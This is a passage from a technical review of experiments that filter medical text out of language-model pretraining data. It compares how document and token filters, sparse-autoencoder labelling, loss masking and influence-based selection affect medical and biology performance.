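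A good ratio isn't enough by itself. A weak filter that raised the medical loss by 0.05 and the biology loss by 0.01 would also have a ratio of 0.2, despite removing almost no medicine. Rises that small also make the ratio unreliable, because a little noise in the medical loss can double or halve it.

The choice of test text matters even more. When Glarou and Jaggi trained a 113-million-parameter model with document filtering alone, its loss on held-out text rose more on bioRxiv than on PubMed, a ratio of 1.29. On exam questions, its task loss rose by 0.49 nats in biology and 1.39 in medicine, a ratio of 0.35. The same filter therefore appears selective on exam questions but not on held-out text.

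The gap may arise partly because the PubMed collection consists of articles, while the bioRxiv test uses dense abstracts. Articles contain long stretches of ordinary scientific prose that the model can predict without medical knowledge, which would make the measured rise on medicine smaller. The exams also ask about school and college biology, which a model can learn from many ordinary web pages, whereas the abstracts report research. A filter could therefore remove much of the specialised material but leave the basics. If so, each ratio is accurate for a different part of biology.

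Rathi and Radford removed medical words from their biology test articles and non-medical words from their medical ones, so their test sets would probably give a lower ratio than raw text. A ratio from their losses shouldn't be ranked with one from Glarou and Jaggi's.

### Written answers

People mostly use models by asking them questions, so it makes sense to test the answers directly. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat and gave them questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of commonly searched medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. For comparison, Rathi and Radford used about 3,000 general requests from the Alpaca dataset, after removing the medical ones.

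The comparison included no set of biology questions, so it can show that a filtered model still follows everyday instructions, but not that it can explain photosynthesis or why antibiotics don't kill viruses. Adding biology questions would be easy, since the models and the judge were already in place. Getting good enough biology answers from the baseline might be harder, because a 1.8-billion-parameter model makes plenty of mistakes even without filtering, and the judge can only detect damage on questions the baseline answers well.

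### Designing and interpreting experiments

All of these tests measure whether a model can predict scientific text or recall facts. A biologist who wants help in the laboratory needs other skills from a model, such as suggesting a suitable control, explaining why a procedure failed or judging whether the results support the conclusion. None of the medical filtering experiments measured these skills, but a model that lost them would be much less useful for research, even if it still knew textbook biology.

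*K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on real requests from scientists, lists several other tests of this kind. LAB-Bench covers reading the literature, understanding protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions), handling DNA and protein sequences, and interpreting figures. Its successor, *LABBench2* (2026), requires written answers in more realistic settings. LifeSciBench, also from 2026, contains expert-level tasks and grades written answers against a list of criteria.

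*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) comes closest to testing experimental design. It has 149 tasks based on 96 published protocols from nine areas of laboratory biology. In each task, a scientist asks the model to extend or change a protocol, and the model must explain its choices. Another language model then grades the answer one criterion at a time. With so few tasks, the margin of error could be as large as ±8 points, so the benchmark would be better for detecting serious damage than a slight decline.

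The models in the medical experiments are far too small for these tests. In BioLP-bench, an older test from 2024, models have to find the mistake in a protocol that would make the experiment fail. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of 12.5% to 25% for four open models. The best of them, gpt-oss-120b, is more than 60 times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest model. A model with one or two billion parameters would probably score close to zero with or without filtering.

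Task loss might be adapted to BioLP-bench, which consists of real protocols with planted errors. Researchers could give a small model the correct and faulty versions of a protocol and compare its loss on the altered step. A model that has learned the procedure should assign the correct step a higher probability. A smaller difference after filtering would be evidence of damage to practical biology, even in a model too small to explain the mistake. This would only test whether the model recognises a sound experiment, which is easier than designing one.

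Researchers would also have to sort the protocols first. BioLP-bench covers 11 techniques, including DNA sequencing, infecting cells with viruses, and ELISA, which hospitals use to test blood for antibodies. Some of that is medicine under Rathi and Radford's definition. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) may contain less medicine, because it covers molecular cloning, which means copying chosen pieces of DNA inside cells such as bacteria. Biologists in every branch use cloning, and most of the steps have nothing to do with patients.

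## How a filter picks out medical text

To filter a corpus, researchers have to decide whether each document or token fits a written definition of medicine. The corpus holds billions of tokens, far too many for people to read, and running a large language model over all of them would be expensive. So researchers have large models label a sample, train a much smaller classifier on those labels, and run the classifier over the rest.

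Picking out whole medical documents is fairly simple, since a language model can be used to classify each page as medical or not. Single tokens are harder to label. Rathi and Radford did it by examining a language model's internal activations as it processed each token.

### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token in the text. The vector encodes information about the token and the text before it. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each contributes to many concepts.

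A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks the vector into more meaningful parts. It approximates an activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each f gives the strength of that feature on the current token. Training pushes nearly all the f values to zero for any given token, which is what "sparse" means. Because only a few features can be active at once, many features match a recognisable subject.

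Rathi and Radford used an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features. It was built for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. One of its features responds to "references to health and medical information", and another to research data about a single drug, Galafold. Later layers gave them better features for labelling, and they suspect this is because the difference between medicine and biology is clearer there.

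To find the medical features, Rathi and Radford then had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a description of each feature and Claude Sonnet 4 decide from the description whether the feature was medical. They discarded features whose descriptions scored below 0.9 on an automated quality check. That left 600, just under 4% of the total.

They labelled tokens with these rules:

1. Label a token medical if at least two of the 600 features are active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average.
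2. Label a token medical if it is next to a medical token and at least one of the features is active on it at all.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more labels change.

In the sentence "She will insert the catheter before lunch", the word "catheter" might strongly activate one feature for medical devices and another for hospital procedures, which makes it medical under rule 1. "The" and "insert" wouldn't qualify by themselves, but if each weakly activates a medical feature, the label spreads from "catheter" to "the" and then to "insert". It stops at "will" if that word activates none of the 600 features.

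Requiring two strong features helps protect biology because many tokens, including some from biochemistry, activate a general health feature without being medical under the definition. Some of the automatic feature descriptions are also poor. Rathi and Radford chose the exact numbers mostly by looking at the resulting labels. Glarou and Jaggi required three active features when they rebuilt the pipeline for comparison, so the two teams labelled tokens by different rules even though their definitions of medicine were nearly the same.

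### Training a small classifier

Rathi and Radford used these labels only to train a smaller classifier, because running Gemma and its sparse autoencoder over a whole corpus would take far too much compute. They also cite research in which sparse autoencoders did worse at classification than simpler methods, as a further reason for this choice. The classifier's training set was 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from 128,000 documents. About three-quarters were academic texts, drawn equally from seven collections ranging from PubMed to a philosophy encyclopedia, and the rest were web pages.

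The classifier needs the text on both sides of a token. In "the virus spread through the office after somebody opened the attachment", only the last few words show that this isn't virology. An ordinary language model processes text from left to right, so its activation vector for "virus" contains nothing about the attachment. Rathi and Radford trained a pair of small language models, one that predicts the next token and one that works through the text backwards. They joined the two activation vectors for each token into a single vector h and calculated the probability that the token is medical:

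p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Only w, a list of weights, and c, a constant, are learned from the medical labels. This last step is simple partly because the labels contain mistakes, which a more flexible classifier could learn to copy.

The table gives the F1 score of each version on tokens from FineWeb-Edu pages.

| Language model behind the classifier | Parameters | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, an existing model | 395 million | 0.812 |
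| Small fill-in-the-blank model trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Two-way pair trained on FineWeb-Edu | 2 × 61 million | 0.880 |
| The same pair with half its text from PubMed | 2 × 61 million | 0.877 |
| Larger pair with half its text from PubMed | 2 × 113 million | 0.885 |
| Final pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.894 |

The two-way pair gave the biggest improvement. ModernBERT and the small fill-in-the-blank model also use context on both sides, but they learn by guessing missing words, which Rathi and Radford think produces less useful activation vectors for this purpose. Adding PubMed text helped slightly on a validation set that was mostly academic papers, but it didn't help on the web pages that the filter has to handle.

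The classifier's F1 of 0.894 measures its agreement with the sparse-autoencoder labels, not with a doctor's judgement. Where it disagrees with those labels, the classifier may well be right in some cases. Rathi and Radford hoped for this because a simple classifier can learn the general pattern in noisy labels without reproducing every error.

Running the classifier adds noticeably to the compute needed to train a small model, but very little for a large one. By the usual estimates, a model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on it. Scoring a token with the final pair therefore takes 0.9 billion operations, while training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on it takes 11 billion, so the filter adds about 8%. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it would add about 0.15%.

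### Masking a token or hiding it

Once every token had a score, Rathi and Radford flagged those above a threshold. They tried two ways to keep the model from learning them.

With loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the text but don't count towards the loss. If mᵢ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, and ℓᵢ is the loss on token i, the model trains on

L = Σ (1 − mᵢ) ℓᵢ

With removal, they also replace each flagged token with a placeholder that is the same for all medical tokens.

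Suppose the text is "She took ibuprofen and the swelling in her ankle went down", and the classifier flags "ibuprofen" and "swelling". Under loss masking, the model is not trained to predict either word, but both remain in the input when it learns to predict "went down". It can therefore learn that swelling tends to go down after somebody takes ibuprofen. Under removal, it learns only that she took something and that something in her ankle went down.

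Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, describe this as the difference between a token's role as a target, which the model learns to predict, and its role as context for later predictions. They replaced 10% of the tokens in a training corpus with plausible wrong words, then masked the loss at those positions. Masking repaired none of the damage and left a GPT-2 model slightly worse than it was without the mask. When they instead kept the loss and marked the wrong words in the model's input, they undid about 40% of the damage. The experiment shows that masked tokens can still affect what a model learns, but it doesn't show how much medicine a model would learn through context, because it used misplaced words rather than medical ones.

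Some researchers want a model to understand text that it doesn't generate. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training a one-billion-parameter model on text that included toxic Reddit posts, but masked the loss on the toxic sentences. The model got better at recognising toxic comments than one trained normally on the same posts, without writing more toxic text. A similar result with medical text might suit a developer who wants a model to recognise medical questions, but it would be a concern for one who wants to remove medicine, because a model that can't write medical text could still understand some of it.

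Removal blocks most of this route but probably loses more biology than loss masking does. If the classifier flags "insulin" in a passage about how cells respond to signals, loss masking leaves the rest of the passage intact, and the model can still learn how the receptor works. Removal replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model learns only about a receptor for an unnamed substance. The placeholders also show where medical text occurs and roughly how long it is.

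### A document filter that catches nearly everything

Glarou and Jaggi's main filter works on whole documents. They had Qwen3-30B label 50,000 random pages from FineWeb-Edu five times each and took the majority label. They split each document into chunks and used an existing text-embedding model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then averaged each document's lists and trained a simple classifier on the averages. The classifier ranks documents by how medical they look, and Glarou and Jaggi removed the highest-ranked ones until they had cut 20% of the corpus's tokens.

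On test documents, this cut caught 99% of the medical ones at a precision of 0.45. By Glarou and Jaggi's own labels, 45 of every 100 documents removed were medical and 55 were not. The filter removes 20% of the corpus, so the non-medical text it discards equals 0.20 × 0.55, or 11% of the corpus. Medicine makes up around 9% of the corpus by the earlier estimate, so the filter discards about an eighth of all the non-medical text.

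Most of the filter's low precision comes from how much text it removes, rather than from classifier errors. If medicine is 9% of the corpus and the filter has to remove 20%, even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 9/20, or 0.45. Glarou and Jaggi removed that much to miss as little medicine as possible. They cite evidence from Shilov and colleagues that a model's loss on the forget domain drops quickly when even a few documents from that domain remain in the training data.

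The next table shows what they gained and lost by doing so. The last two columns assume that medicine is 9% of the corpus. The middle row's precision follows from its recall and the classifier's F1 of 0.78. The figures are rough because they mix shares of documents with shares of tokens.

| Corpus removed | Medical documents caught | Precision | Non-medical text lost, as a share of the corpus | Medical text left in, as a share of the corpus |
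|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 0.94 | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| About 11% (best F1) | 85% | About 0.72 | 3% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 99% | 0.45 | 11% | 0.1% |

Moving from the 5% cut to the 11% cut removes a little under one additional non-medical document for each extra medical document caught. Moving from 11% to 20% removes about six. The threshold with the best F1 is a reasonable compromise if missing a medical document is as bad as removing a non-medical one, but a developer removing a dangerous subject would probably accept the higher ratio.

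A threshold this low is likely to affect biology more than other non-medical subjects. The classifier ranked the extra documents as more medical than the other 80% of the corpus, so they are much more likely to include pages on animal disease, cell biology and nutrition than pages on medieval history. Removing those pages has some benefit, because it also removes the stray medical sentences in them.

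The filter still lets some medical text through. If 1% of it gets through, it makes up about one part in 900 of what remains. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on about 20 billion tokens, so roughly 20 million of those would come from medical documents. The true number could be higher, because the 99% removal rate counts only documents that their annotator recognised as medical.

Token filtering should remove medical knowledge with less harm to biology than document filtering does. Rathi and Radford tested this by varying the thresholds of their token and document classifiers so that the filters removed 3% to 50% of all tokens, then training a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the data. At the same loss on medicine, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology than the document-filtered models. The document classifier had the higher F1 score,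 0.941, but classifying whole documents is an easier task, and removing a correctly identified medical document also removes the non-medical text in it.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford's final classifier disagrees with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they made it worse on purpose. They flipped each of its decisions at random with probability r, which gives an error rate of

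0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping one in twenty of the filter's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to 15%, and flipping one in ten raises it to 19%. The researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise and measured the compute slowdown on medicine. Small increases in error weakened the filter sharply when the error rate was low, but had less effect when it was already high.

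The amount of training text helps explain this. A 521-million-parameter model trains on about 10 billion tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's version of the token filter, the threshold with the best F1 hides 9.2% of tokens. At that rate, reversing one in twenty of the decisions to hide a token would put nearly 50 million flagged tokens back into training, spread across every branch of medicine.

If the aim is to weaken a model's medical knowledge overall, random flips are probably a harsher test than a real classifier's errors at the same rate. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, a classifier might miss most text on one rare disease but classify almost all cardiology text correctly. The model would then know little cardiology but could learn a good deal about the rare disease. In a dangerous field, such a gap could be worse than errors spread thinly across topics, and it might not show up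 in the average loss.

Rathi and Radford also compared the real classifiers from their development work, setting each one's threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens. The more accurate classifiers raised the loss on medicine with less harm to other subjects.

A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold so that it catches nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of other text. Some of the other text survives, and a large enough model may be able to learn the remaining subjects from it. When Rathi and Radford tried this with loss masking, on models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering separated medicine from everything else better as the models grew. But it also raised the loss on the retain domain, and the loss rose further as more was removed. At the 50% setting, which removes half of all tokens, even a perfect ranking would remove 45% of the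 non-medical tokens if 9% of all tokens are medical.

Rathi and Radford conclude that bad classifiers can make good filters if the model is big enough. Their evidence is indirect. They ran the threshold experiment with their best classifier, and a poor one would rank tokens less accurately, so it would have to discard more biology to remove the same amount of medicine. The models were also small, and a much larger one might not recover the lost biology without also recovering the lost medicine.

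Rathi and Radford's results with rough labels are more encouraging. In a dangerous field, there may be no convenient set of features for labeling individual tokens. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, gave every token the label of the text around it, and trained token classifiers on these labels. This method labels every "the" in a medical article as medical, but a classifier gains nothing by flagging "the" because it is just as common in other articles, while "biopsy" appears mostly in medical ones. These classifiers did only slightly worse than one trained on proper token labels. Language models trained on the text they filtered were also slightly worse, and the gap grew with model size.

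Token classifiers could also outperform the weaker classifier, or teacher, that labeled their training text. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier on top of a pair of 13-million-parameter models, had it label new text, and trained the 224-million-parameter pair on those labels. The larger token classifier beat its teacher when they scored both against the better labels. When they did the same with document classifiers, the larger one always did worse than its teacher. They don't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that a document provides only one label while its tokens provide hundreds, so errors on individual tokens can average out.

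All the labels in the medical experiments came from models far more capable than the ones the researchers were training. A company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

### Selecting text by measured influence

Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could remove data according to its measured influence on the unwanted ability instead of its subject.

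In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on knowledge related to bioweapons. They took one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, with about seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the documents that accompany the WMDP questions. They then used a method called MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how much each token changed the final result, and repeated the fine-tuning without the 10% of tokens that had helped most on the WMDP biology questions.

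Leaving out the 10% of tokens selected by influence raised the loss on those questions by 0.062 nats, about 21 times the 0.003 rise from leaving out a random 10%. The effect was still small in absolute terms, because the model gave the right answers about 94% of the probability it had given them before. It evidently learned most of the same things from the other 90% of the tokens.

Random removal is also a weak baseline. The experiment didn't test whether influence beats a topic classifier or does less harm to ordinary biology, which a developer would want to know. It also used a short fine-tuning run on text that was almost all about the forget domain. Influence may have the most to offer there, because a topic classifier can't do much to choose between texts that are all on the topic. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports this problem from an experiment that removed examples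 from a fine-tuning set of bad career advice. The harm classifier used for comparison marked every example as harmful, and the researchers did not trust its finer scores to rank them.

Accuracy is another obstacle. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned 400 copies of GPT-2 on different parts of a dataset and checked how well several methods had predicted the differences between the copies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, MAGIC scored 0.98, while TrackStar, which is much better suited to very large datasets, scored 0.18.

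MAGIC can calculate influence only after a complete training run. To use it on pretraining data, a developer would have to train a model on all the medical text, then train another without the influential part. Using a small trial model would take less compute. Matlin and colleagues note that in the toxicity work by Coalson and colleagues, tokens chosen with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for models of up to a billion parameters trained on the same text. This may work less well for medicine, because a model that small knows very little of it. Matlin and colleagues point out that influence is hard to measure on a test where the model scores close to chance.

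Methods that need less compute may get most of the benefit of influence scores. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that two simpler methods did about as well as influence, with roughly a tenth of the compute, at removing harmful examples from the data used to turn a model into an assistant. Matlin and colleagues propose using influence only to discover what makes some text useful for an ability, then building a lightweight classifier to look for that property. Rathi and Radford already use a compute-intensive model to produce labels and a small one to filter the corpus, so influence scores could in principle replace the sparse-autoencoder labels without changing the rest of the pipeline.

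## Experiments that removed medicine and tested biology

Two groups trained language models on data filtered to remove medicine and tested them on biology, and their results seem to disagree. Rathi and Radford reported no noticeable drop in biology exam scores. Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering harmed performance on biology exam questions a quarter to a third as much as on medical ones, but harmed performance on biology research papers more than on medical ones. Differences in how they tested explain most of the disagreement, but not all of it.

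The experiments are similar enough to compare fairly closely. Glarou and Jaggi copied Rathi and Radford's model design and most of their model sizes. Both groups trained on FineWeb-Edu, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The main difference in training is the optimiser, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Rathi and Radford used AdamW, a standard optimiser, while Glarou and Jaggi used the newer Muon for their main models.

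### How much medicine the filters removed

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes. At each size, they compared an unfiltered baseline with a document-filtered model and two token-filtered models, one using loss masking and the other using token removal. They set each filter's threshold to maximize F1.

At 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000× on medical text, and filtering documents caused one of about 30×. Compute grows with the square of model size, so a 30× slowdown means the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The 30× estimate is easier to trust than the 7,000× one because Rathi and Radford trained baselines both larger and smaller than 330 million parameters.

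Both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered models did improve on medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the baseline. Suppose the baseline's loss falls as aC^(−α) and the filtered model's as bC^(−β), where C is compute and β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives a slowdown of

(b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The slowdown therefore grows as a power of compute. It would grow about 30-fold between the smallest and largest models in the experiment if β were half of α, but would only double if β were nine-tenths of α.

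The filter also has to start early in training. Rathi and Radford started loss masking partway through training in models of up to 521 million parameters. Starting 40% of the way through made the filter around ten times less effective.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance (25%) on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Document filtering was enough to bring scores near chance, so these exams can't measure much of the difference between a 30× slowdown and a 7,000× slowdown. Token filtering still lowered scores further on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU.

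Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the models' written answers to common medical questions. The token-filtered models did far worse than the baseline, but Rathi and Radford give inconsistent figures for the gap. Their text says the answers were 4 times less relevant and coherent and 10 times less correct, while the chart's caption says 3 times and "up to" 20 times. The figure of 20 may apply only to the worse of the two token-filtered models. That would explain the difference in correctness, but not why the text reports a larger drop in relevance and coherence than the caption.

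The revised version of February 2026 still has both sets of numbers. Such multiples are unstable when a model gets almost nothing right, since a handful of extra correct answers could reduce a multiple from 20 to 10, but the direction of the result isn't in doubt. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Document filtering did less damage to the answers. None of the filters did much harm on everyday requests from Alpaca, although Rathi and Radford measured that on a single run.

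### What Rathi and Radford found in biology

Rathi and Radford also describe the biology exam results in two ways. In the text, they report "no noticeable degradation" on any of the retained subjects, but they write in the caption that token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no effect on the other subjects. The revised version has both statements.

The caption is probably more accurate, because the biology questions cover some human physiology. The two statements also differ only a little, since on an exam this short, one reader might call a drop of three or four points slight and another might not notice it.

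The loss on biology articles is a finer measure. Rathi and Radford show it in graphs and give a headline slowdown only for medicine (7,000×), not for biology. Their best evidence that biology can survive filtering comes from comparing the two kinds of filter at many strengths.

In that comparison, at 521 million parameters, token filtering consistently reduced performance in biology less for the same loss of performance in medicine. Rathi and Radford call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that it did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

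An example with three documents of 1,000 tokens each shows why this should happen. A page on heart disease has 700 medical tokens, a chapter on cell biology has 150, and an article on farming has 20. A document filter that drops the heart disease page removes 700 of the 870 medical tokens and loses 300 other tokens. To remove most of the rest, it has to drop the cell biology chapter too, losing 850 biology tokens to remove 150 medical ones. A token filter can hide those 150 medical tokens and keep the biology. Real token filters make mistakes, but this one would have to hide most of the chapter by mistake to do as badly.

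The test probably makes token filtering look somewhat better than it is, because the token filter and the biology test share the mistakes of the same labelling method. The document filter was trained on Claude Sonnet 4's labels, so its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the gaps in the test. Correcting for this bias seems unlikely to reverse the result at every filtering strength, because documents that mix medicine and biology are a real problem for document filtering.

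### What Glarou and Jaggi found

Glarou and Jaggi give the most complete numbers on how filtering affects biology, though they used filtering only as a comparison for their own method, which also trains the model to do badly on medical text. The table shows how much each filter raised the task loss on exam questions, relative to the unfiltered baseline, and the selectivity ratio of biology to medicine.

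| Parameters | Filter | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 | 0.35 |
| 113 million | Token | +2.39 | +0.80 | +0.16 | 0.33 |
| 224 million | Document | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| 224 million | Token | +2.47 | +0.61 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 521 million | Document | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 | 0.29 |
| 521 million | Token | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 | 0.28 |
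| 1,030 million | Document | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.35 |
| 1,030 million | Token | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.33 |

The document filter removed 20% of the corpus at every model size. The token filter hid 15% of tokens for the three smaller models and 20% for the largest, so its last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

Expressed as probabilities, these rises mean that the largest document-filtered model gave a typical token of the correct answer 28% of its former probability in medicine, 64% in biology and 97% in general subjects. With token filtering, the figures were 5%, 36% and 89%. The loss was clearly largest in medicine, but the drop to 36% means that the token-filtered model lost some biology too.

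The selectivity ratio in the table stays between 0.24 and 0.35 for two very different filters and four model sizes, even though the rise in medical loss more than doubles between the weakest filter and the strongest. One possible explanation is that a fixed share of the biology exam is medicine. If a third of its questions were about the human body, and filtering harmed only those, the ratio would be about a third no matter how strong the filter was.

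A third is probably too high for a general biology exam. But if a fifth of the questions concern human physiology or disease, and filtering harms them as much as it harms the medical exams, they would account for 0.25 nats of the 0.44-nat rise in the largest document-filtered model's biology loss. More than half of the apparent damage to biology would then come from removing medical knowledge, as the filter was meant to do. Loss on the remaining questions would rise by about 0.23 nats on average, which cuts the probability of a typical answer token by a fifth.

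On ordinary web pages, the document-filtered models had slightly lower loss than the baseline, by 0.02 or 0.03 nats at every size, while the token-filtered models had higher loss, by 0.02 to 0.06. The extra text that replaces the removed pages probably explains much of this difference, since a document-filtered model trains on about 25% more of every kind of remaining text. When a token filter hides a fifth of the tokens, the model still uses compute to process them but learns nothing from predicting them.

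The web pages also make the document filter look slightly better than it is. Glarou and Jaggi measured general loss on pages that had passed the same filter, so any subject the filter removed by mistake is missing from both the training data and the test. The general loss doesn't measure the harm from removing those subjects.

### Why research papers gave the opposite answer

On research papers, Glarou and Jaggi's smallest document-filtered model had a selectivity ratio of 1.29, so filtering appears to have harmed biology more than medicine. A version trained with AdamW had a ratio of 1.41, so the choice of optimiser doesn't explain the result. On the biology exam, every model in the table had a ratio well below 1, so chance doesn't explain why the exam results differ from the research-paper results.

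Medical content in the bioRxiv abstracts can explain only part of the ratio. Even if the abstracts were as medical as PubMed and otherwise similar, filtering would raise the loss on both collections equally and the ratio would be 1, so something else must be raising it above 1.

The conflict between the exam and paper results comes mainly from the small rise in PubMed loss, which is remarkably low for a filter that catches 99% of medical documents. Document filtering raised that loss by only 0.23 nats at 521 million parameters and 0.21 at 1,030 million. If the rise was similar at 113 million, the bioRxiv rise there was about 0.3 nats. On exam questions, the same model's task loss rose by 1.39 nats in medicine and 0.49 in biology. The rise on exams would then be about six times the rise on papers for medicine, but less than twice for biology.

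PubMed loss seems to be a poor measure of medical knowledge for these models. Glarou and Jaggi briefly trained the 113-million-parameter filtered model on PubMed, and its PubMed loss returned to the baseline's after only 130,000 tokens, roughly the length of one novel. Its medical task loss didn't improve, going from 1.36 nats above the baseline to 1.39. That is too little text to teach medicine, and the model seems to have learned how such papers read, including their layout, stock phrases and most common terms. Much of the original PubMed gap must have come from not knowing these features.

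A gap in the model's knowledge would also raise the average loss less on a long article than on a short abstract. An article on a drug may name it fifty times, and after the first mention or two the model can copy the name from earlier in the text. An abstract ends soon after introducing its terms, so the model has to rely more on what it learned in training. Glarou and Jaggi could test this by using PubMed abstracts alone, which would make the two collections much more alike.

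The filter may also have damaged the model's knowledge of research-level biology but not of the basics. FineWeb-Edu probably contains fairly few pages written like molecular biology papers, and a 20% cut is likely to discard a large share of them.

The evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Training a model with the narrower 5% cut would help separate them, because that cut removes hardly any non-medical text. If the model's bioRxiv loss still rose more than its PubMed loss, the difference between abstracts and articles would be the likelier cause. If the ratio fell sharply, the likelier cause would be the discarded biology pages. Until that is tested, the exam results are better evidence about textbook biology, and the effect on research biology remains uncertain and could be considerably worse.

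### How far the two studies agree

The studies differ in how much text their filters removed, which passages they scored, and how they marked the exams. These differences could produce different results for biology.

| | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter | Best-F1 threshold, marking 18% of documents | Most medical documents, up to 20% of tokens |
| Token filter | Best-F1 threshold | 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model |
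| Medical text for testing | PubMed articles without their non-medical words | Whole PubMed articles |
| Biology text for testing | bioRxiv articles without their medical words | Whole bioRxiv abstracts from 18 subjects |
| Exam measure | Share of questions right | Loss on the correct answer |

The two document filters are more alike than their error rates suggest. They removed similar shares of the corpus, so they may well have removed mostly the same pages. The low precision of Glarou and Jaggi's filter doesn't show that it was far cruder, because the groups counted different amounts of text as medicine and each judged its filter by its own labels.

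The token filters probably differ more, though not by enough to explain everything. In Rathi and Radford's data, 18% of documents are marked medical, and half the tokens in those documents make up 9% of the corpus. At least another 19% of documents are over a tenth medical, which adds about 2%. If documents in each group are of average length, Rathi and Radford's token filter hid roughly 11% of tokens or more. Glarou and Jaggi chose 15% for their smaller models, rather than the 9.2% that gave the best F1, because 15% matched the general loss of their own method. Their main token filter should therefore have harmed biology more than Rathi and Radford's did, especially at 20%.

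The choice of test passages could account for most of the difference on research papers. Rathi and Radford scored mainly the medical words in their medical articles, so sentences about sample sizes and funding don't dilute their medical loss. Suppose Glarou and Jaggi's largest baseline had a PubMed loss of 2.6 nats. The 0.21-nat rise from their document filter would then be about 8%, which corresponds to a slowdown of about 5× with a scaling exponent α of 0.05. At the same α, Rathi and Radford's 30× slowdown corresponds to a rise of 19%, or 0.48 nats from the same baseline. If half the words in a PubMed article were non-medical and filtering didn't affect them, Glarou and Jaggi's rise on the medical words alone would be 0.42 nats, close to 0.48.

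The assumed numbers are guesses, so the close match is partly luck, and Rathi and Radford's model was larger. Still, the calculation shows that a 30× slowdown and a 0.21-nat rise could come from filters of about the same strength. Rathi and Radford's cleaned biology articles would also show less damage than whole articles.

The important difference between the exam results is whether answers were marked right or wrong or scored by their probability. A rough conversion suggests that both groups could have seen similar damage. Suppose an unfiltered model gets 40% of biology questions right, which is 15 points above chance, and its medical score is about as far above chance. Rathi and Radford's filters removed nearly all of that 15-point lead in medicine. If the biology score falls by a quarter to a third as much, as in Glarou and Jaggi's results, it should drop by roughly four or five points,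 which is about the exam's margin of error.

The relation between task loss and exam scores isn't a straight line. The drop in scores might be smaller, since task loss can exaggerate damage. Glarou and Jaggi don't report exam accuracies, which could settle this, and Rathi and Radford don't report task losses.

Rathi and Radford found token filtering clearly more selective than document filtering, but in Glarou and Jaggi's results the two methods have almost identical selectivity ratios at every model size. At 1,030 million parameters, where both filters removed 20% of tokens, token filtering raised the task loss 2.4 times as much as document filtering in medicine and 2.3 times as much in biology. By that measure, token filtering was stronger but barely more selective.

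The two findings can both be correct, because Rathi and Radford compared filters that did equal damage to medicine, while Glarou and Jaggi's token filter did far more damage to medicine than their document filter. Removing the last part of a forget domain usually does the most damage to other knowledge. Their document filter had already caught 99% of medical documents, so to match the token filter's effect on medicine, it would have to discard whole pages of biology to remove the medical sentences scattered through them. A weaker token filter that raised medical task loss by only 1.27 nats might well raise biology loss by less than the 0.44 nats of document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi tried several strengths of token filtering at 113 million parameters, but they compared general loss and resistance to retraining, not biology loss.

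Task loss may also overstate the damage from token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi used removal, so their model was never trained to produce a word that the filter had flagged. If the correct answer to a biology question is "antibodies" or "the liver", the model will give it a very low probability even when it has learned the surrounding biology. A document-filtered model still trains on such words in the pages that pass the filter. Some of the 1.01-nat rise in biology loss therefore probably comes from particular words. This is still practical damage, because a user who asks the model a biology question needs it to produce those words.

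Given these results, "no noticeable damage" is too optimistic a description of filtering in general. A fair estimate is that filtering damages performance in textbook biology up to a third as much as in medicine, and a good part of that damage is on questions about the human body. Outside the life sciences, document filtering does almost no damage and token filtering does a little.

### What happens as models grow

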